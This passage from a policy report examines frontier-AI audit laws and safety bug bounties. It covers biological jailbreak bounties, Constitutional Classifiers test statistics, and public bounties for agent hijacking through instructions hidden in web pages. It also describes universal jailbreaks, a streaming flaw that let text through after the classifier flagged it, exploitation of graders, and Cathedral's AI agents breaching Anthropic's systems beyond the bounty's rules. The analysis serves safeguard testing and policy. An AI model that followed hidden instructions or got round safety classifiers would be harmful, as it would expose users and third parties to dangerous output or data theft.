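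However, a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years, because catastrophes are rare and weak safeguards may go unnoticed until one happens. Victims would have little chance of holding it responsible, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

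There is a reasonable case for some protection, because few organisations would assess frontier AI if a single mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill removes most of the financial risk of carelessness and relies on a new government office to detect careless work. Capping an IVO's liability might be a better compromise than nearly abolishing it.

Another problem is that IVOs would have few customers. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill covers only a handful of companies, and even fewer would be very large. Five developers cannot support many competing IVOs. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and they were truly independent.

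### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Business groups have objected to the state laws. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance told the California State Assembly that the AI audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly. The trade group Chamber of Progress called the Illinois audit rules "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review.

Cost is the weaker of these objections for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a basic audit is around 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois's law covers. That cost could burden smaller firms, but California does not require them to buy an audit and Illinois's law does not cover them.

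The lack of standards is more serious. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. The newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Audits of very different rigour could therefore meet the same requirement, as Desai warned about the White House accord.

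Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill after Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns. To make the audit rules clearer, lawmakers specified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit. They also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

California may help fill the remaining gap. Its IVO criteria are due eight months before the first Illinois audits, so a developer could choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit. Illinois would not have to accept the designation as proof of competence, but the designation would be better evidence than a firm's own marketing. Levi and colleagues also suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would give auditors some practice.

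The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report may show regulators exactly where a company's practice differs from its rules, and could become evidence in a lawsuit. Cooley therefore advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If companies use privilege to hide important records from auditors, the audits will be much less useful. Auditors should at least state in their reports which documents a company withheld for this reason.

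### One federal law or several state laws

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say developers need a single national standard, but the differences between state laws are fairly small. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois and New York give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also counts a risk as catastrophic only at 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the threshold in Illinois and California. A company could usually comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule.

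The states have also tried to prevent duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent rules on audits and incidents, once the state has formally recognised that law. California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse similar audits they have already paid for.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois audit law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets of this restriction. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide which AI systems their agencies buy. Their attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

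Much of California's audit system might survive because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers. The November proposal to make independent testing compulsory probably would not. The bill's list of forbidden subjects mentions neither the proposed shutdown powers nor the cap on recursive self-improvement, so courts would probably have to decide whether those survive.

If the federal office worked well, the exchange could be a good one. A very large developer would face licensed verifiers and fines of up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a year without an audit, whereas Illinois could fine it $1 million for the first missed audit. The federal bill would also let prosecutors and officials see more of what auditors find.

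The new office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVO licences and important changes to models. It would also have to review every developer's incident reports, judge applicants' technical plans and decide when an IVO had failed. The bill funds the register of developers through fees but provides no dedicated money for this other work.

If federal licensing starts slowly, Illinois could lose its power to require audits before any federal verifier has examined a company. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for new clients, and if the office never licensed anyone, they would never need one. The limits on state law do not depend on licensing. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state audit laws continue until the first federal assessments were complete.

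## Invitation-only bounties for defeating biological safeguards

A developer can open a bug bounty within weeks, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders who get past the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Anyone can apply, but each company vets applicants before admitting them. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, Anthropic was the only one with a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first such bounty that same month.

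### How the closed programmes work

Both companies protect their models with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A participant who wants to defeat these safeguards goes through seven steps:

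1. Application: according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic reviews applications continuously and sends invitations through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties.
2. Confidentiality: the participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), she may say that the programme exists and that she takes part. Without permission she may not reveal a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.
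3. Access: the company names the model in scope. Anthropic gives participants free access to a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced one.
4. Questions: the company sets a fixed list of dangerous questions about biology, which participants must keep secret.
5. Test: at OpenAI, one prompt has had to produce answers to every question, starting from a clean chat and without triggering the company's moderation system. Anthropic looks for a technique that works across a wide range of questions and produces highly specific answers.
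6. Reward: Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and may give smaller awards for partial success.
7. Use of the finding: OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, takes measures against it and tests again. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever participants submit, for safety research and to develop its models.

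The companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because one dangerous answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first closed test, argues that a non-expert would need detailed help with most of the steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer at each, he gets all ten about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak would remove this obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise treats repeated, tailored help as a greater concern than a single answer that slips past one layer of defence.

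### How the terms changed

Anthropic began in August 2024 with a bounty round that covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, participants tested unreleased safeguards. The next round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), dropped hacking and ended on 18 May 2025. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites.

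OpenAI's first such bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten-question format but added the rule against triggering moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and accepted only attacks made through Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this round into a continuing programme and doubled the reward.

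| Programme | System tested | Subject of the questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
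| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Classifiers on its most advanced model | Biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Biology | $50,000 |

Continuing programmes suit AI better than short rounds, because a company may change its filters the week after a round ends. But outsiders can't always tell what a continuing programme covers. OpenAI promised to tell its participants about changes in scope, but it announced the programme in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the programme covers that model.

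In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several different prompts. The April 2026 terms contain no such prize, only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. This change made the bounty less informative, because a real attacker who needed five prompts instead of one would still have all the answers.

### Anthropic's first closed test and the public demonstration

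The 2024 round was the first large test of Constitutional Classifiers. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment, and 183 actively participated over two months. Each tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions.

An AI grader compared participants' answers with those from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could then try once more.

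Participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours.

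The claim that no one found a universal jailbreak was true only under a strict definition of "universal". Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, which would count as universal if a majority were enough. Sharma and colleagues reply that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report passed on more than five questions.

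They also excluded one report that at first seemed to succeed on every question. A programming error had let the system keep sending text for a short while after the classifier flagged it. The exclusion makes sense in a study of classifiers, since the classifier had worked, but an attacker would still have received the answers.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

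### What 4,720 hours without a success can prove

If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n* per hour.

For the closed test, 3/4,720 is about 0.00064 per hour, or one universal jailbreak every 1,570 hours. The ends of the confidence interval for the hours give one every 1,080 or every 2,470 hours. So the test was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were rare, but it could not rule out finding one in a few thousand more hours.

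The public demonstration produced one success in 3,700 hours, or 0.00027 per hour. This is below the upper bound from the closed test, so the two results are compatible. At that bound, we would have expected two or three successes. A single success also gives only an imprecise estimate. The 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of hours, which for the demonstration means one success every 780 hours.

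If we count the excluded report as a success in the closed test, that test's bound rises to one success every 1,000 hours. So what we count affects the bound about as much as the uncertainty about the hours does.

The assumptions behind the calculation fail in several ways:

- The systems differed. The prototype in the closed test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be unacceptable in a product. A filter that blocks so many harmless conversations will naturally stop more attacks as well. The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons, and its automatic grader gave participants faster feedback.
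- Hours are not equal. An hour from an expert who has studied the system for weeks is worth more than a newcomer's first hour. If the four successes in the demonstration had come at a steady rate, all four would have fallen in the last two days less than 1% of the time. Participants probably learned as they went, and the prizes may have attracted more effort.
- Real attackers have other motives and resources. They may work for months, run automated searches or share methods. On the other hand, they have no grader to tell them whether an answer is correct, and the company can ban them or change its filters while they work.

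An average over all participants also obscures how quickly the best ones succeed. In later rounds on a similar system, participants found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each by the finders' own estimates. Even a rate as low as one per 1,570 hours could mean that most participants would never succeed while a few would need less than a working week.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

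The later figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of four versions of the classifiers with bounty participants. The paper calls a jailbreak "high-risk" if it passed on at least six of eight questions. The last column counts only jailbreaks that passed on all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed on all eight |
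|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that judges each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence, a cheap one and a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The programme helped Anthropic's engineers. Attacks on the earlier design revealed two general weaknesses, and Anthropic redesigned the system to address them. The last version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

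The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the last version, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the first closed test's only because participants spent less time on the last version. Counting attempts leads to a similar conclusion, since at the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average and none about a third of the time.

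The result is somewhat more impressive because conditions had become easier for the attackers between rounds. Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with their grading criteria. But it had also replaced four of the eight questions, so the rounds are not strictly comparable.

The third row shows most clearly that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some for the same system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this took the experts substantial effort and automated tools. The system had not changed, so the results differed because the bounty had not attracted, or not equipped, the people who could succeed.

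OpenAI had a similar experience with the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute found universal jailbreaks and filed more than a dozen detailed reports, many of which led to fixes. Unlike bounty participants and real attackers, the institute could see unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and it tested with account bans switched off. By the end, it needed sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user.

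An unclaimed bounty is therefore reasonable evidence that attackers who resemble the participants, with similar time and tools, would also fail. This evidence is useful because OpenAI's main concern at its "High" capability level is novices who want to make known pathogens, and few novices could match an experienced participant. But a novice could use a jailbreak that a more skilled person has published. Anthropic addresses this danger by accepting reports of jailbreaks from public sites.

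None of OpenAI's announcements about its biological bounties gives the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of successful reports. Without these figures, an outsider who hears that nobody has claimed the $50,000 cannot tell whether the safeguard is strong or whether nobody tried to defeat it.

### Secrecy and public learning

A working biological jailbreak is worth keeping secret because someone could use it before the company repairs the safeguard, and it may work on other developers' models. The company also needs to keep its test questions secret, since people who know them in advance could prepare answers that satisfy the grader.

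OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's covers the classifiers, the models and the other participants' identities, and it still applies after Anthropic fixes a flaw. Other developers may therefore spend months rediscovering a weakness that OpenAI or Anthropic has already paid to learn about.

Secrecy also leaves participants with little protection if they disagree with the company. Anthropic decides what counts by its "sole criteria and discretion". If a participant believes she has found a serious flaw, but the company rejects her report and repairs nothing, she still needs its permission to publish. In ordinary software security she could eventually publish without permission, which puts pressure on companies to act. An auditor with access to rejected reports could check whether the company had judged them fairly.

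*Constitutional Classifiers* and its successor show that a company can publish a lot without giving away a working attack. Anthropic has reported the number of participants, hours, attempts, successes and payments, as well as its own grading errors. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that companies also publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed. For biology the examples would have to be vague, but totals would be almost useless to an attacker, so OpenAI could publish them for every round.

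### Narrow scope and coverage

With a short, fixed list of questions, participants know what they have to achieve and graders can compare attempts. If companies accepted any worrying answer about biology, their staff would have to judge thousands of reports in which the model had only repeated a textbook.

The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the first closed test, four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. A company that wanted a reassuring result could choose topics its classifiers already handle well. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would need answered, but outsiders can't check whether a company has followed this advice while its list is secret. An independent biologist could review the list confidentially and report whether the questions are realistic.

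A fixed list of questions also rewards only one kind of failure. OpenAI expects attackers to probe its models persistently and ask for help as problems arise, yet participants in the GPT-5.5 round had to get answers to five preset questions with one prompt. Someone with a biology degree may need help with only two difficult steps. Cunningham and colleagues widened this gap between the test and the expected attacks by reducing the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, to encourage universal ones. This is sensible if universal jailbreaks are by far the greatest danger, but it gives participants less reason to report narrow ones.

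Limiting a bounty to one product has a similar drawback. The GPT-5.5 round covered only a desktop coding application, so it would not have rewarded a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT, which many more people use.

Vetting keeps out applicants who might misuse what they learn, and it reduces the number of poor reports. But it can also exclude skilled people, because some of the best jailbreakers are amateurs without a professional record. The Forum post suggests letting such applicants prove their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

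### How large the reward should be

Anthropic's first closed test cost $95,000, or about $20 for each hour that participants worked, and the public demonstration cost about $15 an hour. People skilled in both biology and AI security are rare and could earn far more elsewhere. Participants in many bounties also work for their reputation, but a confidentiality agreement prevents them from showing anyone what they found. A company that requires secrecy should therefore expect to pay more.

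Rewards also have to rise as safeguards improve. If a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours of work on average, a $35,000 reward is worth $70 an hour to a participant who expects to win it. If better classifiers raise the average to 2,000 hours, the same reward is worth $17.50 an hour. Fewer people will try, and the bounty may go unclaimed partly for that reason.

The bounty works by paying honest people to find a jailbreak before a terrorist does. It would make little sense to set the reward by what the jailbreak is worth to the terrorist, because he wants to use it and won't sell it to the company at any price. The reward does have to compete with what other people might gain by selling a jailbreak or posting it online for attention, and for some of them $50,000 may not be enough.

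It is more useful to compare the top reward with OpenAI's other spending. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at one dollar an hour, this would cost as much as 14 top rewards. Automated search can try far more prompts than people can, but Cunningham and colleagues still recommend regular human testing, because defences developed using only artificial tests may fit those tests too closely.

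Very large rewards could also tempt participants to hold back a flaw in the hope of a higher price, or employees who know about a weakness to secretly pass it to a friend. Companies could limit these risks by paying well for partial results and reserving the largest sums for the worst flaws. The Forum post proposes a higher maximum reward for jailbreaks that guide someone without expertise through the whole process of making a weapon.

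Both companies can afford a $1 million reward. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful model in June 2026, citing security concerns, and that it took two weeks to restore global access. Two weeks without its best product would cost a company of Anthropic's size far more than the reward.

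## Public AI safety bounties and the legal protection of outside testers

The biological bounties admit only vetted people and pay for one kind of failure. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for other kinds of failure. OpenAI (2026) says it complements the company's older security bounty by covering abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities.

### What OpenAI pays for

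The programme runs on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and covers four main subjects:

- Agent hijacking: an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a user's AI agent follows them, doing something harmful or leaking the user's private information.
- Harmful actions by the agents themselves, if the tester can show that plausible and material harm would follow.
- OpenAI's own secrets, such as answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason.
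- Account abuse, such as ways to get around a ban or the controls against automated sign-ups.

The agents in scope include the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Testers may also report flaws in the connections between agents and outside services such as email. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it, but it decides the amount for each report.

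Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as explaining that it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward requests for general improvements.

OpenAI's security bounty had long excluded all model safety issues, which OpenAI said in the rules "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The new programme mostly keeps to this view, since it pays for the safety problems that most resemble software bugs. It also covers only active products. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype, so a bounty hunter could not have tested it or earned anything for a warning about it.

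### The programmes at Google and Microsoft

Google moved its AI bounty into a separate programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by prompt injection among the programme's main subjects. The two descriptions are compatible if Google pays for harm to a victim and not for the injection alone. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* follows the same principle, excluding prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

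| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2026 | October 2025; part of a broader abuse programme from 2023 | October 2023 |
| Products | Agents such as Atlas and Codex | Search, Gemini apps and core Workspace applications at the highest rates; other AI features at lower ones | Copilot in browsers, Windows, phone apps, WhatsApp and Telegram |
| Pays for | Agent hijacking, harmful agent actions, leaked company secrets, account abuse | Unauthorised changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters | Code injection, faulty access controls, information leaks and other security flaws |
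| Does not pay for | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, alignment issues | Harmful content, leaked system prompts, a model that only pretends to run code |
| Top reward | $7,500 | $20,000 | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |

None of the three companies pays the general public for a jailbreak that produces dangerous knowledge. Microsoft's rules direct anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, whose public bounty excludes jailbreaks.

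### Testing the critique of low rewards and narrow rules

In June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticised the programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as too narrow. Its most specific complaints were about OpenAI's programme, for which Bugcrowd showed only six rewarded reports and an average payment over the previous three months of $250, the minimum. The post also objected to the rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, and to the lack of any public record of what OpenAI had accepted or rejected.

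The post dates the programme from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, which makes the total of six rewards look worse than it was. Days after the announcement, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* found two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $500. OpenAI may have run the programme privately before announcing it, which would explain both the earlier date and the quick rewards. Either way, the public had been able to take part for about three months at most when the post appeared, and four of the six rewards came in that time.

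The complaint about low rewards is better supported. If each of the four later reports earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. A low average isn't unusual. OpenAI's security bounty paid an average of about $591 when Quinn checked, despite a maximum of $100,000. But Google paid much more for AI flaws when it recruited people to look for them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. Google's separate AI programme had paid out $350,000 when TechRadar published *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

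These figures do not show why OpenAI rewarded so few reports. Its products may be hard to attack, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. Skilled testers may have decided that $7,500 was too little for weeks of work, or OpenAI may have rejected valid reports. Knowing how many reports were submitted and why any were rejected would help distinguish these explanations, so the complaint about missing records is the most important of the three.

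Google has gone further on publication, though not far enough to meet this complaint. Google's *Expanding Transparency* (November 2026) announces that the company's main bounty programme will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix, starting with those submitted on 1 December. It does not mention the AI programme or rejected reports. The same threshold would not be useful for OpenAI, because its top safety reward is below $10,000.

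The objection to the 50% rule is partly mistaken. In OpenAI's announcement, the rule applies to agent hijacking and data theft, not to every report. The post quotes another rule, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the tester can show that the result was not a fluke, so a rare but severe failure might qualify. But a tester who finds an attack that works 10% of the time can't tell in advance which rule OpenAI will apply, and may not bother to report it.

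### Why a statistical failure is hard to report and repair

An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps on the same version. Staff can follow the steps, find and fix the faulty code, and then repeat the steps to confirm the fix. The first person to report the bug gets the reward, and later reports count as duplicates.

A prompt that makes a language model fail once may then work normally many times. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes how hard it is for staff to judge a report they cannot reproduce. They or the tester may have made a mistake, or the failure may happen only once in a hundred attempts. Even a screen recording may not be enough, because closely related models respond differently and further training can make a flaw disappear and come back.

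Staff may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce a rare failure. If a failure has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, staff who try 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing it. They need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A computer can run these attempts cheaply if someone has kept the exact model, settings and conversation. Microsoft asks testers for the conversation's identification number, which should help.

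A 50% threshold still leaves uncertainty. Suppose staff try an attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass more than a third of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would fail about one time in six. A fair rule would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

The percentage is also a poor measure of the damage. If an attacker plants hidden instructions on a page that 100,000 agents visit, a 1% success rate produces 1,000 victims. Another attack may work 60% of the time but only in unusual circumstances, so that it reaches 50 agents and produces 30 victims. OpenAI's threshold favours a report of the second attack. It would make more sense to base rewards on the success rate, the number of people exposed and the harm to each of them, although the company would have to estimate the last two.

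Jailbreaks are also hard to fix. Engineers can block the reported wording or train the model to refuse it, but a slightly different wording may still work. Google found it difficult to decide when two jailbreaks are duplicates. A company that treats each variation as new may pay many times for one weakness, but if it treats them all as duplicates, the bounty gives testers no reason to check whether the fix worked.

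Google also justified excluding jailbreaks on the grounds that they usually affect only the user's own session. This is a reasonable basis for excluding a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not one that produces instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

### Too many reports to check

AI tools have made reports much easier to write but not much easier to check. This can be a problem even when the reports are good, as it was for curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data.

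The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019 and ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. In LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complains that worthless AI-written reports took a long time to debunk and exacted a "serious mental toll" on the team.

The bad reports then disappeared, but the total kept rising. The project resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that by April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In May, *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quoted Stenberg as saying the project received more than one report a day. In October, the newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) described a stretch of several days with about ten a day.

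In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the improvement in reports mainly to better AI tools and points out that many other projects saw it too, so it would be wrong to credit the end of payments. By October he no longer accepted the word "slop". Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would leave users unsafe.

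On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* adds that Intel had suspended a bounty of up to $100,000 per flaw, though Intel has not confirmed that AI-generated reports were the reason.

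Google and curl may disagree less than it seems, because a report can be accurate without describing a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong, since the patch proposed in that report would have created the flaw the report warned about. A bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would have rejected 40 of the 45 reports, although 36 of those 40 described real bugs.

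The time a company spends checking reports for each confirmed vulnerability depends on the share of reports that qualify. If each report takes two hours to check, the company spends about 13 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 40 hours when 5% are. Checking ten reports a day would take 20 hours. Rewards are a small part of the cost of each confirmed vulnerability, so a company that raises them without hiring more staff may get more reports than it can check.

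Programmes have tried several ways to reduce the load. In May 2026 Google shifted its Android and Chrome rewards towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find and offered extra money for proposed patches, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). Paying for patches moves some of the work to the tester, but staff still have to check each patch. TechRadar cites an experiment by 1Password in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

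The curl team now discusses reports of low and medium severity in public and keeps only the more serious ones private. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, argues in a comment quoted by Elektroniktidningen that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find again the next day. This argument would not make it safe for an AI company to publish a working biological jailbreak. Even so, if other people can find the jailbreak with the same tools, secrecy gives the company less time to fix it than it might expect.

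The forum post suggests letting AI models grade submissions. The models could remove obvious duplicates and repeat a test the hundreds of times needed to reproduce a rare failure. But participants in Anthropic's first closed test got high scores partly by exploiting its automatic grader, so a person should still check any report the grader rates as severe and a sample of those it rejects.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

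A bounty protects testers only while they stay within its rules. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached confidential records. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both companies' accounts.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

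Both could be partly right, since a tester may intend no harm and report a real weakness but still go further than the company allowed. OpenAI's rules, for comparison, tell testers who come across other people's data to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. A tester who follows such a rule can prove that the weakness exists but not how much data an intruder could have taken. To show the full damage, she would have to keep going and invade the privacy of the people whose records she reads.

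AI agents make this boundary harder to respect, because an agent can open many records before anyone notices that it has reached the first. A tester who uses agents should limit in advance what the agents can open, and keep complete logs. With such logs, an independent reviewer could establish when Cathedral found private data and what its agents did next. Without the logs, the public has to rely on the accounts of two companies that each have a reputation to protect.

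### The proposal for a safe harbour

Many people test AI models without accessing a company's internal systems. They ask a public chatbot for things it should refuse, which may still violate the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that such terms deter honest research, because testers have to imitate the misuse that the terms forbid. Researchers feared that companies would close their accounts or sue them. Some companies offered researchers special access, but a company that chooses who gets access can favour friendly researchers.

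Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows reasonable rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour, in which the company does not suspend accounts for such research. Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, and people who lost an account could appeal.

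Technical protection against account closures matters because most researchers will never face a lawsuit, but an automated system can close an account within minutes. A researcher halfway through a study then loses access to the model and perhaps to her test records.

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop companies from suing. It also defines research in terms of security flaws, so researchers who study whether a model gives racist advice or helps users make poison can't be sure that it covers them.

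### Sharing reports of flaws between companies

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what happens after someone finds a flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and many products run on the same underlying model. A tester who wants to warn everyone affected may have to find several reporting forms, and some companies may not have one.

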